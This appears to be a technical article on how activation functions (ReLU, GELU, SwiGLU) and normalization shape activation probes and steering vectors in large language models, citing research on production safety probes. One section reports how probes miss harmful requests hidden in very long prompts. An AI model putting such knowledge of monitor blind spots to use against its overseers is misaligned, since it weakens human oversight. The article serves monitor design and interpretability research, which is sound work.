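# How Activation Functions and Normalization Affect Activation Monitoring and Steering

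## What a monitor reads and where the nonlinearities sit

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, the last of which produces scores for the next token. The vectors along the way are the model's activations. Activation monitoring means computing something from them while the model runs, usually to flag a behaviour such as deception or compliance with a harmful request. Activation steering means changing them, usually by adding a fixed vector, so that the model behaves differently without retraining.

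A typical monitor takes a weighted sum of activations, and a typical steering method adds a vector to them. Most of the computation inside a layer is also linear, because multiplying by a weight matrix takes many weighted sums at once. The nonlinear steps are the weighting step inside attention, activation functions, which apply a curve or cutoff to each number separately, and normalization, which rescales whole vectors. Where activation functions and normalization sit in the layer determines what a weighted sum can detect at a given point and how later steps change an added vector.

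### One token's path through a layer

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the usual layout, known as pre-norm, as

output = F(LNorm(input)) + input

Here F is either an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, or an MLP sublayer, which works on each position separately. The sublayer's output is added to its unchanged input. The running total is the residual stream, which has one vector per token position. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two open-weight models in the *DeepSeek-V4* report by DeepSeek (2026), has 61 layers and a working width of 7,168 numbers.

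*Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes a standard layer in the style of Meta's Llama models: RMSNorm, attention, RMSNorm, and a SwiGLU MLP, with each sublayer's output added back to the residual stream. Software can read or alter the numbers at every step as a token's vector passes through the layer.

1. The stream on entry, x. A steering vector added here stays in the running total for all later layers.
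2. The normalized input to attention, n = RMSNorm(x). A vector added here reaches this layer's attention and leaves the stream itself alone.
3. The attention output, a. This is the only step at which information from other positions comes in.
4. The stream in mid-layer, x′ = x + a. Adding a vector to a or to x′ has the same effect.
5. The normalized input to the MLP, n′ = RMSNorm(x′).
6. The pre-activations, g = W_gate n′ and u = W_up n′, with one entry of each per neuron.
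7. The post-activations, h = SiLU(g) ⊙ u, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Adding δ to h adds W_down δ to the stream.
8. The MLP output, m = W_down h.
9. The stream on exit, x″ = x′ + m, which is the next layer's entry.

After the last layer, a final RMSNorm rescales the vector, and one more matrix turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

The nonlinear steps are the two normalizations, the weighting inside attention, and the activation function, which turns pre-activations into post-activations. The other steps are matrix multiplications and sums. A linear readout of a matrix multiplication's output can be rewritten as a linear readout of its input. For example, a weighted sum w·m of the MLP output m equals (W_downᵀw)·h, a weighted sum of the post-activations h. A linear readout of the post-activations can't be rewritten as a linear readout of the pre-activations in this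 way.

### The formulas

The oldest of the common activation functions is the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smoother relative. They started from a random switch that keeps the input z with probability Φ(z) and replaces it with zero otherwise, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The average result of that switch is the function:

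GELU(z) = zΦ(z)

Replacing Φ with the logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) gives the SiLU, which also goes by the name Swish:

SiLU(z) = zσ(z)

Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed two fast approximations to GELU, including zσ(1.702z). At z = −1, this approximation gives −0.154, while the exact function gives −0.159, so anyone recomputing a model's activations offline should check which version the model's code uses.

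A gated layer has two projections where the older MLP had one. SwiGLU applies SiLU to the first and multiplies by the second, while GeGLU does the same with GELU:

SwiGLU(n) = SiLU(W_gate n) ⊙ (W_up n)

Each neuron's output therefore depends on two numbers and can be large and negative. For example, a gate of 2 and an up-projection of −3 give 1.762 × −3, or about −5.3.

Normalization acts on a whole vector x of d entries. With μ for the mean of the entries and s for their standard deviation,

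LayerNorm(x) = α ⊙ (x − μ)/(s + ε) + β

RMSNorm(x) = α ⊙ x/(r + ε), where r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

The gain α and bias β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and has no bias.

In the table below, the three activation functions treat each input separately. The last two columns treat the five inputs as one vector, with a gain of 1, no bias and ε left out.

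| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 | −1.732 | −1.627 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 | −0.577 | −0.465 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 | 0.577 | 0.697 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 | 1.155 | 1.279 |

The first two rows matter most to a monitor. SiLU gives a higher output for an input of −3 than for −1, because the curve falls from zero to a minimum and then climbs back towards zero as the input grows more negative. The derivative is zero at the minimum. For SiLU, this condition reduces to z(1 − σ(z)) = −1, which holds at z ≈ −1.28, where the output is −0.28. For GELU, it is Φ(z) + zφ(z) = 0, with φ the normal density, which holds at z ≈ −0.75, where the output is −0.17.

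So neither function is order-preserving or injective. For example, SiLU maps both −3 and roughly −0.34 to −0.142. ReLU preserves order in the weak sense that its output never falls as the input rises, but it maps all negative inputs to zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted the dip as a possible advantage, since a curved, non-monotone function may approximate complicated functions more easily. In their tests, GELU had slightly lower error than ReLU, for example 7.89% against 8.16% on the CIFAR-10 image set. A designer can reasonably want a non-monotone function for this reason, but someone setting a threshold on a single neuron probably doesn't.

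The normalization columns preserve the order of the inputs but not their scale, so doubling all five inputs would leave both columns unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so an input of 0 becomes 0.116.

### What current open models use

Gated MLPs and RMSNorm are now standard in open models. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, updated in April 2026, lists the switch from GELU to SwiGLU as one of the few visible changes since GPT-2 in 2019. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most common gated variant in high-performance models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers an open family from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, keeps SwiGLU and introduces a grouped form of RMSNorm. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) specifies RMSNorm, and *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) lists GeGLU as common to the Gemma family. LayerNorm still has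 marginal uses, such as in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which applies it to image patches before they enter the language model.

The textbook SwiGLU formula is no longer exact for some of the largest models. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in its training loss to extreme values in the MLP layers, and in response clamped the up-projection to the range from −10 to 10 and capped the gate at 10. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a smoother version named SiTU-GLU. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives its formula as

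W_down[c₄(g) σ(g) c₂₅(u)], where c_b(z) = b tanh(z/b)

Each design keeps a neuron's output between -100 and 100, but the dip on the negative side remains because σ(g) still brings the product back towards zero when g is very negative. A monitor also can't distinguish a large value from a larger one near the caps.

The placement of normalization also varies. Gemma 2, 3 and 4 apply a second normalization to each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains that in Gemma 2 this changes the MLP's output before it joins the stream, so a steering vector added before this normalization is rescaled too. The paper also warns that "post_attention_layernorm" refers to this extra step after attention in Gemma 2's code, but to the normalization before the MLP in Llama and Qwen. A monitor ported by layer name between Gemma 2 and Llama or Qwen would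 attach to the wrong vector without raising an error.

Many of these models also split the MLP into smaller MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, with 3,072 neurons in each. Six routed experts and the shared expert run for any given token, so 21,504 of the layer's roughly 1.18 million neurons are active. A monitor tied to one neuron in a routed expert has nothing to read when the router doesn't pick that expert.

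The larger change is to the stream itself. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel vectors at each position, in a scheme called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Stacking the four as the rows of a matrix X, a sublayer F updates them by

X_next = BX + C F(AX)

A blends the four vectors into the single vector that the sublayer takes as input, C spreads the output back over the four, and B mixes them with one another. The model computes all three afresh from the token's own state, so "the residual stream" now refers to four vectors and a blend whose weights vary from token to token. B's entries are non-negative, and its rows and columns each sum to 1. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing leaves the total of the four vectors unchanged. The total changes only when scaled sublayer outputs are added, much as an ordinary stream does. That total is a natural first place to try a conventional probe,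 though the algebra doesn't show how well the probe will do. DeepSeek (2026) retained a revised form of the scheme in its later V4.1-Flash model.

Kimi K3 instead uses attention residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with this component, says it replaces plain addition with a weighted sum of earlier layer outputs, using separate weights for each token. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3's 93 layers form eight blocks, and each sublayer draws on at most nine sources: the input embedding, summaries of the finished blocks, and the running total of the current one. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* puts the added cost at about 4% for training and 2% for inference, for a small but consistent gain. A steering vector added in an early block therefore reaches a later layer only in proportion to the weight that layer gives the block,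 whereas plain addition would carry it forward automatically.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe computes one number from an activation x:

s = w·x + b

A linear monitor flags the behaviour when its score s passes a threshold. To build the monitor, an engineer collects activations from examples with and without the behaviour and fits w and b to the labels, keeping the model's own weights frozen. The vector w is a direction, and s measures how far the activation lies along it. Computing s on a stream of width 7,168 takes 7,168 multiplications per token, which is very little compared with the 49 billion parameters that DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates.

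A steering vector v is a direction used to change the activation x rather than to read it. At run time, the software replaces x with x + λv, where λ sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over texts that show the target behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not.

Probes and steering vectors of this kind need someone to name the behaviour in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually far more of them than x has entries:

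f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training penalizes reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once, so only a few of the coefficients f are above zero for a given token. Researchers call these coefficients latents and try to work out after training what each one responds to. A monitor can then track a latent, and a steering method can add its direction to the activations. The ReLU in this standard form keeps latents from being negative, whatever the sign of the underlying activations.

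The large dictionary reflects the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only the second is present, a readout along the first gives −0.5 instead of 0, and a ReLU removes that error. When the first and second are both present, the same readout gives 0.5 instead of 1, and no activation function can correct it. Superposition therefore works well when few features occur at once. High dimensions reduce this interference, because two random directions in 7,168 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.012.

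The architecture only partly determines whether single coordinates of the residual stream mean anything, but in a plain pre-norm model with RMSNorm, it gives none of them a special role. Rotating the whole stream and counter-rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's outputs unchanged, because rotation preserves length and the gains can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. A probe should therefore look for directions. LayerNorm weakens this symmetry slightly because it singles out the direction along which all entries are equal.

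Unlike the residual stream, the hidden layer of an MLP is not rotationally symmetric, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), while applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (0.71, 0.71). The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, so it is reasonable to examine them individually, although superposition may still make one neuron respond to several unrelated things. These properties follow from the architecture alone, and training can add others. For example, trained models have massive activations in a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream, which its symmetry gives no reason to expect.

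### Information that is present and information within reach

A linear probe may fail because the activation contains no information about the behaviour, or because the information is in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. A more flexible probe can help in the second case, but no probe on the same activation can help in the first.

A ReLU neuron outputs 0 for pre-activations of both −3 and −1, so no classifier can tell the two cases apart from that neuron's output alone. Other neurons may still distinguish them, and so may the residual stream, which carries x′ past the MLP. SiLU maps the same pre-activations to −0.142 and −0.269. It keeps the two values distinct but reverses their order, so a threshold tuned on pre-activations will sort the two cases incorrectly.

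Nonlinear steps can also put existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. Suppose a neuron's gate and up-projection are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the label is whether their signs agree. No linear probe on the pair classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly. After SwiGLU, the outputs are 0.731 and 0.269 when the signs agree, and −0.731 and −0.269 when they differ, so a threshold at zero classifies all four correctly.

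A linear probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much information an activation contains, so it is sensible to compare it with the accuracy of a small nonlinear probe at the same point. If the nonlinear probe does much better on held-out examples, the information is present but the linear probe missed it. If both fail, the information may still be present, because the nonlinear probe may also have been too simple or had too few training examples.

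## Choosing the point in a layer at which to read

A monitor on an MLP layer can read the residual stream, the normalized input, the pre-activations or the post-activations. The layer computes each of these from the one before, so later points can't contain information that earlier ones lack. A linear probe still sometimes does better at a later point, as in the earlier example where SwiGLU made matching signs easy to detect.

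| Reading point | What the layer has discarded | What the model can still use | What a linear probe can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, x′ | Nothing yet | All of it, in this layer and later ones | Anything that lies along a direction |
| Normalized input, n′ | The vector's length and, with LayerNorm, its mean | All of it, but only in this MLP | The same directions, on a standard scale |
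| Pre-activations, g and u | Usually nothing more | Whatever gets past the activation function | The same as from n′ |
| Post-activations, h | The size of negative values (ReLU) or the order of some of them (GELU, SiLU) | Whatever the down-projection passes to the stream | Combinations that the activation function has made linear, but little of the negative range |

Pre-activations usually keep all the information in the normalized input n′, because the up-projection maps it to a wider space, often four times as wide as the stream. If the columns of the up-projection matrix are linearly independent, the pre-activations determine n′ exactly, and every weighted sum of n′ equals some weighted sum of the pre-activations. A probe that uses all coordinates then has the same best possible accuracy at either point, but n′ has fewer numbers to read. A single expert can be too narrow to preserve all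 of n′. Each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 3,072 gate values and 3,072 up-projection values, while the stream has 7,168 dimensions, so at least 1,024 dimensions of n′ cannot be recovered from that expert's pre-activations.

A probe on the post-activations h can read information that later layers don't receive. A down-projection from 4d neurons to a residual stream of width d maps at least 3d independent directions to zero. If harmful and harmless examples differ only along one of those directions, a probe on h can separate them perfectly even though the difference doesn't reach later layers. The probe may still predict well, but adding a steering vector to h along that direction would do nothing. Refitting the probe on the MLP output, m = W_down h, shows whether the difference reaches the stream.

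### Two negative pre-activations

If two states of a model give one neuron pre-activations of −0.2 and −3, ReLU turns both into 0. GELU gives −0.2 × 0.421 = −0.084 and −3 × 0.00135 = −0.004, so the outputs differ by 0.08 instead of 2.8, and their order is reversed. SiLU gives −0.090 and −0.142, which happen to be in the original order.

In an example without normalization, the residual stream has two entries, (−0.2, 1) in the first state and (−3, 1) in the second. The neuron takes the first entry as input and adds its output to the second. With ReLU, it adds 0 in both states, so the stream leaves the layer unchanged. With GELU, the stream leaves as (−0.2, 0.916) and (−3, 0.996). With either function, the first entry still differs by 2.8 between the states, because the layer adds its output to the stream (x″ = x′ + m) instead of replacing it.

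The difference would disappear only if the MLP added its exact opposite to the stream, and a model can learn to do this. For example, a second ReLU neuron with the opposite input weight has pre-activations of 0.2 and 3 and passes both on unchanged. If it adds them to the first entry, the result is 0 in both states. The stream therefore keeps information by default but isn't guaranteed to, and a probe that works at one layer can fail ten layers later because the layers in between have overwritten the information it used.

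### Reading single neurons

Individual neurons can be read before or after the activation function. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did both in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained probes, each limited to a handful of neurons, for more than 100 features in seven open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes used activations after GELU, where the privileged basis makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. For plots, they used the values before GELU, because GELU compresses negative values into a spike near zero and hides the shape of their distribution.

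Such a plot can reveal responses that GELU hides, as with one neuron in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). The paper reports that the neuron's pre-activation averages −2.0 and rises above 3.5 on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Its lowest values, below −6.4, are mostly on "is" and "are". GELU barely changes the values for speech verbs, but it maps a pre-activation of −2.0 to −0.046 and the lowest values to within a billionth of zero. The tokens with the most negative pre-activations therefore look the most neutral after GELU.

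Most neurons have activations near zero on any given token. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that about 3% of post-ReLU values in Google's T5 model were above zero, compared with roughly half in a network with random weights. It also reports that pre-activations are strongly skewed toward negative values with GELU too. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) describes the residual stream, by contrast, as not sparse at all, even where the hidden layer feeding it is sparse.

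Single coordinates are therefore more useful in the hidden layer than in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best coordinates after multiplying the same activations by a random matrix, and the neurons predicted compound words better. A single neuron can still be misleading. They found three neurons that each fired on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of the three separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else they tried.

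### Where production probes read

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes read the residual stream at every token, from one fixed layer in the middle of the model. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed.

The main finding is that detection depends heavily on how the probe combines tokens. The simplest probe, which averages a linear score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of code. Averaging dilutes a few high scores among many low ones. If 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. The team's preferred probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest average, and it missed 3%. A probe that learns which tokens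 to weight missed 88% after training on short prompts and 1.3% after training on long ones, but training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

Looking for a peak makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because a high score anywhere in the prompt can trigger one. A linear probe that took the highest value of a moving average missed under 2% of the long attacks, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The choice of probe design mattered much more than the random seed used in training. On a weighted error measure, the best design scored 0.025 and the averaged linear probe 0.064, each at its median seed, while picking the best of 100 seeds typically lowered the error by 0.003.

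Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, note that the useful depth varies by task and model. They put their standard linear probe 80% of the way up the model, around layer 26 of 32. They also built a version that doesn't require choosing a layer. It joins the residual streams of all layers into one long vector and describes that vector by its angles to a few hundred reference examples.

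They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For unsafe completions, the all-layer version scored 94.9% on one set of prompts and 87.5% on another, compared with 96.5% and 88.6% for the chosen-layer version. For predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, the all-layer version scored higher, at 81.8% compared with 77.9%. Using all layers instead of choosing one therefore lowered AUROC only slightly on the safety tasks.

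With the all-layer version, a probe trained on one model can also be used on another, which isn't possible with raw coordinates because each model has its own. The two safety scores fell to 86.4% and 83.6% after this transfer, even though the researchers had used other models to select the best probe.

A builder who chooses a layer should use validation data to do so. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) probes gated neurons at every layer on 113 tasks and reports the layer with the best test score for each task. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but choosing a monitor's layer this way would make the monitor look more accurate than it will be in use.

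### Whether the model loses information about the prompt

With so many steps that aren't injective, one might expect a model to lose track of its input as the layers go by. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under certain conditions, it almost never does. Write r(s) for the final vector at the last token of prompt s. Their theorem states that, with probability 1 over the random initial weights,

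s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

The proof has three steps.

1. GELU, attention and LayerNorm are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly around any point. The squared distance between r(s) and r(s′) is then a real-analytic function of the weights.
2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw of weights has no chance of landing in it. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and the researchers construct one. For example, they set an attention head to copy the first token at which the prompts differ.
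3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it can't flatten a solid region into one of those thin sets. Training therefore creates no collisions.

The theorem can hold even when parts of the model are non-injective, because prompts are discrete. GELU sends some pairs of numbers to the same output, but the countable set of values that prompts can produce almost never contains such a pair. Similarly, the sine function is periodic but takes a different value at every whole number. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise treats language models as invertible on a restricted set of inputs but not on arbitrary ones.

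The proof doesn't cover every current model because it requires analytic functions. ReLU isn't analytic, and neither are the hard clamp in DeepSeek-V4 and the all-or-nothing selection of experts. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent and exact arithmetic, whereas developers train large models with other optimizers and rounded numbers. Searches for collisions provide better evidence for real models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no collisions. They then took the ten closest prompts in each of two small models, extended them with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collisions among 343 billion pairs per model.

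They conclude that missing information isn't the reason when a probe fails. That seems right for the residual stream at the last token, at least for information about the prompt. It doesn't apply to a single neuron, and it is of little use for linear probing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Any distance above zero is enough for injectivity, but a linear probe works only if harmful prompts fall consistently on one side of a boundary.

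Unlike a probe, the method that recovers prompts from activations searches for tokens that reproduce those activations. It takes the residual stream vector at every position, runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the first vector, then moves to the next position. When guided by gradients, the search recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens.

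A method that recovers the prompt from activations produces text that a monitor usually has already. That text contains all the information in the request, but someone still has to work out whether the request is harmful. Similarly, sin(n) identifies the whole number n, but no threshold on sin(n) separates even numbers from odd ones.

### Why some coordinates of the stream stand out

In trained models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest, even though no activation function acts on the stream and so no coordinate should stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream.

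They measured the effect by kurtosis, taken over the entries x_i of one token's vector with mean μ:

kurtosis = mean of (x_i − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x_i − μ)²)²

If features pointed in random directions, the entries would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A single entry of 50 among 1,279 ordinary ones raises the kurtosis to about 560. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3.

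The researchers then tested the possible causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm with one gain for the whole vector left the outliers at least as large as before. Rotating the finished model's weights barely changed its loss, which counts against the idea that rounding errors favour certain coordinates.

Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream looked normal and the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so a model doesn't need special coordinates to work.

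That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. On the first step, a gradient of (1, 0) gives an update proportional to (1, 0). Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), gives an update proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Plain gradient descent (SGD) would take steps of equal length in both cases. The researchers attributed the effect to Adam only provisionally, because they hadn't trained a model without it.

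Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam and SGD on a 12-million-parameter model. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained larger models, with 130 million parameters, using a single normalization gain and a modified attention that lets a head attend to nothing. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5 with SGD plus momentum, and 3 with a version of Adam that keeps its running estimates in rotated coordinates. With the rotated Adam, kurtosis rose to 381 when each coordinate had its own gain, and to 323 when the model used ordinary attention.

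Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found much the same at 1.4 billion parameters. Switching from Adam to Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, lowered excess kurtosis only from 1,819 to 1,575. Adding a single-gain RMSNorm and an extra projection next to the embeddings lowered it to 0.04, with almost no change in benchmark scores. Adam is therefore probably a major cause, but replacing it isn't enough. This matters for current models because some, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

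A coordinate with unusually large values may still contain little information about a particular token. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports that deleting the largest coordinate from the inputs to attention in a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.7 to 448.7. Replacing the coordinate with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.9. The model therefore relies on the coordinate mostly as a constant, and a constant only shifts the threshold of a linear probe.

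Outliers also affect how a monitor should store and scale the activations it reads. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports excess kurtosis in Llama-3.2-3B of 24 at the normalized attention input, 4.5 at the normalized MLP input and 222 at the post-activations. Rounding to four bits produced an error of 10% of the signal's power at the MLP input and 38% at the post-activations. Rotating the vectors first cut both errors to under 3%, so a monitor that compresses saved activations should rotate them before rounding.

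Rotating the activations does not change the results of a linear probe with an ordinary squared penalty on its weights, but it does if the engineer rescales each coordinate separately or uses a penalty that favours a few coordinates. In those cases, comparing the kurtosis of the model's activations before and after a random rotation quickly shows whether outliers could be influencing the fit.

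## Deciding whether to keep negative values

A linear probe can use negative activations as easily as positive ones, because its weights can have either sign. A ReLU inside the model removes negative values during training, so it affects what the model learns. Using a ReLU in a sparse autoencoder, or examining only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, also removes or ignores negative values, but this affects only the information available to the monitor and is much easier to undo.

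### How the activation function shapes what a network learns

*Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compares ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to sort noisy points from four clusters into two classes, with clusters 1 and 2 in one class and clusters 3 and 4 in the other. They then fitted linear classifiers to the hidden layer to see what information it still contained.

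The classifiers recovered the two classes from both the ReLU and tanh networks. They also did well on groupings that weren't part of the labels, such as clusters 1 and 3 against clusters 2 and 4, but during training their accuracy on these rose in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks. The tanh networks came to arrange their activations by label, while the ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' arrangement.

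The explanation lies in how gradient descent updates a hidden neuron's input weights w:

Δw ∝ Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a training input, εᵢ is the network's error on it times the neuron's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 1.5 on cluster 1 and −0.2 on cluster 2, and the network's output should be higher on both. With ReLU, the slopes are 1 and 0, so the update moves w only towards cluster 1, and the neuron comes to respond mainly to that cluster. With tanh, the slopes are 0.18 and 0.96, so the update moves w about five times as strongly towards cluster 2 as towards cluster 1, and the neuron ends up responding to both in much the same way. A layer of tanh neurons therefore tends to erase the difference between the clusters, which a layer of specialized neurons would preserve.

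When Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, although the capped function never goes below zero, so negative outputs are not the cause. The most important factor is whether the function flattens out at both ends. GELU and SiLU flatten out only on the negative side, so by this argument they should behave more like ReLU, though the experiments did not include them. DeepSeek-V4's cap of 10 affects only extreme values, so it probably makes little difference.

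The result also depends on the task. When each class occupied two opposite corners of a square, so that no straight line could separate the classes, both tanh and ReLU networks kept the input's structure. Adding enough noise to the training inputs also made tanh networks keep it. The contrast between tanh and ReLU also appeared in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and in convolutional image classifiers, though its size varied.

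The better activation function for a monitor depends on what the monitor detects. Suppose a company trains a network to separate spam from ordinary messages and later wants a probe to identify each message's language. A tanh network will have pushed English and German spam together, leaving less difference for the probe to detect than in a ReLU network. But tanh may be better for a spam probe. In the simplest version of the task, classifiers fitted to some of the clusters transferred better to the others in tanh networks, so a spam probe fitted on English messages would be more likely to work on German ones.

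The effect is probably weaker in a language model, because predicting one of many thousands of tokens requires much of the input's structure. It may matter more for models with only a few outputs, such as a safety classifier or a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.

### Negative pre-activations and grammar

GELU and SiLU let small negative values through, but a trained model doesn't necessarily use them. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) tested whether models do by setting negative pre-activations to zero in about 1% of the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B.

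To choose the neurons, they ran Wikipedia text through each model and collected every neuron's pre-activations, which in these SwiGLU models are the gate values. They rescaled each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which is the average distance the values would have to move to match it. A normally distributed neuron scores 0, and one that takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, scores about 0.54. The highest-scoring neurons in each layer are the "Wasserstein neurons".

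These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. The researchers also measured this directly, by dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs. In Llama, the top 1% of neurons by this ratio were mostly these same neurons, and choosing neurons by the ratio led to the same conclusions.

The intervention replaces each chosen neuron's pre-activation a with max(a, 0) just before the activation function. Because SiLU(0) = 0, a SwiGLU neuron then outputs 0 whenever its gate pre-activation is negative, regardless of its up-projection. For example, with a gate pre-activation of −1.28 and an up-projection of 3, the output changes from −0.84 to 0.

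Kong and colleagues used two controls. One clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The other clamped the most normally distributed neurons, adding more until perplexity had risen by as much as it had with the Wasserstein neurons, which took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

They then ran two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE. Each test pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one and measures how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. They also ran eight multiple-choice benchmarks on science, common sense, reading and truthfulness, and the table shows the average score across these eight.

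| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% clamped | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama | Eight other benchmarks | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| Mistral | Eight other benchmarks | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
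| Qwen | Eight other benchmarks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

Clamping a random 1% of neurons changed no grammar score by more than 0.3 points. In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons brought TSE close to chance and harmed the other benchmarks much less, while clamping the matched control harmed the other benchmarks more than TSE. This pattern did not hold in Qwen, where grammar scores fell less and the other benchmarks fell about as much with 1% of neurons clamped as with the matched 20%.

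The drop is also much larger on TSE than on BLiMP. TSE covers only three kinds of grammatical dependency, such as subject-verb agreement, while BLiMP covers 13 broad categories. The evidence is therefore strong for a few constructions in two models and weaker for grammar as a whole. Clamping early layers has the largest effect. Clamping only the first four of Llama's 32 layers raised errors by 20% on words such as "ever", which need a negative context.

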